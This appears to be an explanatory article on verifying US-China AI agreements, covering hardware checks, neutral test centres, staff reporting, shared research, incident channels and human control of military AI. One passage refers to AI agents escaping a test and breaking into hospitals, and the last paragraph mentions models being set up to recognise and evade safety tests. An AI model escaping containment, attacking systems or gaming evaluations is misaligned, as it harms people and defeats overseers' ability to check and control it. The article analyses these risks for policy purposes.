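The chips could also help with verification. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on data that the other party cannot read and then signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions. Each government would also have to trust its rival's suppliers, since China might use chips from Huawei and the United States chips from Nvidia. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

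Their own proposal tries to let each side run tests without seeing the other's secrets. If the United States were checking a Chinese model, it would work roughly like this:

1. Equipment that both sides have inspected records a short code for all the data and software the Chinese data centre uses. The code does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would change the code.
2. The developer later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
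3. The neutral centre recomputes the code to confirm that the developer has sent the same data.
4. It then runs secret American tests on the model and reports only whether the model complies.

The Americans test the Chinese model without seeing it or showing the Chinese their tests. If this worked perfectly, it would remove the trade-off between transparency and security that has made arms control so difficult.

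Harack and colleagues think that, with a serious effort, states could design and install suitable devices outside the chips in as little as several months, and verify rules on data centres within a few years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They outline a plausible answer to every problem they found, but expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until research has advanced considerably. Their caution seems justified, because an intelligence service would attack such a system with far more money and patience than an ordinary hacker, and nobody has yet tested a complete system against that kind of attack. In April, Harack (2026) was still writing in *AI Verification* about what new verification tools could make possible.

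### Staff and spies

A secret training project needs staff, some of whom may report it. According to Baker and colleagues, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If a breach requires 200 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. If the government can manage with 20 trusted people, the chance falls to 18 percent.

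In a police state, whatever frightens one person into silence will probably frighten the others, so people don't decide independently whether to speak up. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular meetings between inspectors and staff. If inspectors routinely meet everyone in private, a meeting doesn't identify anyone as an informer. Inspectors could also question employees separately about the same work and look for contradictions.

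These methods are ready to use now, and they make the technical checks harder to evade, because tampering with sensors or chips also requires accomplices. But nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. They will probably become less useful as AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will know about a breach.

National intelligence agencies can monitor a rival without its permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from these agencies. They may be the best chance of finding an undeclared data centre. But a government that publishes its evidence may expose its source, and the accused can call the evidence a forgery. Harack and colleagues also doubt that spying can provide a reliable, continuous view of everything a rival's data centres compute.

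How much this matters depends on the kind of agreement. Harack and colleagues assessed whether several kinds could be verified with the tools that existed in 2025, and whether they could be after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable with 2025 tools | Verifiable after five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
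| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

### Research that rivals can share

The United States and China could develop verification tools together, which would give each more reason to trust the tools. But joint research carries four risks, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025): it may speed up the development of dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to plant a hidden weakness. Their paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assesses four areas of research against these risks.

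Rivals can work together on verification at fairly low risk. A method for proving how much computing power a developer used doesn't make anyone's models more capable. One side might plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance, so the researchers suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Designing hardware together is riskier, because each side may have to explain how its existing equipment works.

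*Protocols*, such as agreed procedures for reporting an accident, also look fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main risk is that a government will use the process to favour its own companies.

*Infrastructure*, such as computers or software for safety research, is harder to share because a rival could use it to build more capable models. *Evaluations* can be harder still. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains information about biological weapons. Two governments could safely compare how they organise such tests, but they would have good reason to keep the questions secret.

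Bucknall and colleagues based this ranking on their own judgement of the risks and did not set out to compare the benefits. It is still a sensible place to start, and there is a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents people from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and each country was safer if the other had them.

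### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader could also share some discoveries with a laggard that agrees to give up a dangerous line of work. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, studies this kind of deal and uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its precedent. Under that treaty, states that promise not to build nuclear weapons get help with nuclear power.

The leader could pay the laggard to drop out of the race. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth nothing, and racing costs each side 1. A laggard with a 30 percent chance of winning expects 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 from the race, while the leader expects 10 × 0.7 − 1 = 6. If the laggard drops out in return for 3, the leader keeps 7 and both do better. But the leader will have less and less reason to keep paying as it pulls ahead.

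But the leader may keep improving its technology while it pays the laggard. Once the laggard's chance of winning falls below 10 percent, racing would leave it worse off, so the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and may prefer to race while it still has a chance. A single large payment doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared discoveries can solve this commitment problem because they keep the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal.

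Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for coming first are high, such a deal is possible only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. The example suggests why. A laggard far behind can't threaten the leader enough to make it share. A laggard almost level with the leader, with a 48 percent chance of winning, would want discoveries worth at least 3.8, and the leader may not have that much to share that its rival doesn't already know.

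The deal can survive imperfect monitoring. For example, a leader that hides a discovery often can't sell products based on it without revealing it. But the laggard must still face some risk of being caught if it secretly continues the dangerous work, which brings back all the problems of verification.

The nuclear history is encouraging, since about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. But American promises to defend allies also helped, and critics think that help with nuclear power sometimes spread weapons technology. Safe discoveries may be harder to separate from dangerous ones in AI. Uranium for a power station needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a model that gets better at finding faults in software is immediately better at both repairing and attacking it. A deal of this kind would therefore work best for discoveries with a narrow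 use, such as ways to stop a model from helping terrorists.

American policy is moving away from such a trade. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent argued that keeping a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A large lead might protect the United States for a while, but if Stafford and Trager are right, it could also remove China's reason to expect an American promise to last.

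### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* mentions only human control of the decision to fire. If the agreement covers only that decision, a government could still use AI to detect attacks, and a false warning might be as dangerous as letting AI decide to fire.

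Little followed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, an interest both governments share. The two governments held the first round in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

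According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted them to show that major powers can compete and still act responsibly, and his case for the dialogue didn't depend on their interests converging.

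udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round. It is unclear whether they met that day.

It is also unclear what either side would have to report. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly how serious an incident must be, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Each government would also have to learn of an incident before it could warn the other. If Washington had to wait for a report under California's law, which allows 15 days for most incidents, its warning to Beijing would be slow.

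If American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into Chinese hospitals, Washington would want Beijing to know it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the claim alone proves little. Washington would be more believable if it sent a warning before Beijing noticed, along with the details needed to stop the agents, because a deliberate attacker would ruin its own attack by doing the same. An agreement on the warning channel could therefore list the technical details each warning must include.

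### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip controls. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

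TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do. An officer who approved 200 targets an hour would have 18 seconds for each, and an observer might reasonably doubt that he was making the decisions himself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations, and that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its enemies.

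Harack and colleagues found limits on AI-enabled weapons the hardest to verify of all the agreements they considered, and this understanding is probably at least as hard to verify. The software that recommends a target may need only a few chips, so counting data centres won't help. Inspectors would have to see how a command post works in wartime, and no army is likely to allow that. The understanding may still hold where each side wants human control anyway, because generals themselves fear that a machine could start a war by mistake. It is most likely to fail where a few seconds' delay could lose a battle.

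### Different rules with the same protection

The record so far partly supports the view that the rivalry allows little more than talks and warnings. After more than two years of diplomacy, the two governments have not announced any limit on AI that either can check. The chip controls suggest that Washington would rather stay ahead than negotiate as an equal. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

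Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis led to fairly quick cooperation between bitter enemies, and that a disaster or near miss involving AI might do the same. But governments can't develop sensors and neutral data centres in the middle of a crisis. If they want the option of a verified agreement later, they have to pay for the research now, and they can do much of it without agreeing on anything.

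The two countries could also cooperate without adopting the same rules. Bucknall and colleagues think protocols are easier to agree on if they specify outcomes and let each country decide how to achieve them. Developers in both countries have already made their own safety commitments. World Trade Organization food safety rules similarly require an importing country to accept a different method if the exporter can show that it gives the required protection.

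For example, suppose American testers catch 90 percent of dangerous models before release, and monitoring after release stops half of the rest. A Chinese licensing office catches only 80 percent, but strict limits on who can use a model stop three quarters of the rest. Either way, 5 percent of dangerous models get through, so neither country gains by insisting on its own system. This approach suits two governments that dislike foreign regulators, because each could keep its own laws and institutions.

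But two systems that look equally good on paper may not be equally easy to evade. If a fifth of dangerous models in one country escaped its rules, 24 percent of them would get through instead of 5 percent. Each government would therefore need evidence of how the other's system works in practice. For released models, it could collect much of that evidence itself by trying dangerous requests and counting how many succeed, although a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and block them. It could not test models that the other side uses only in secret.
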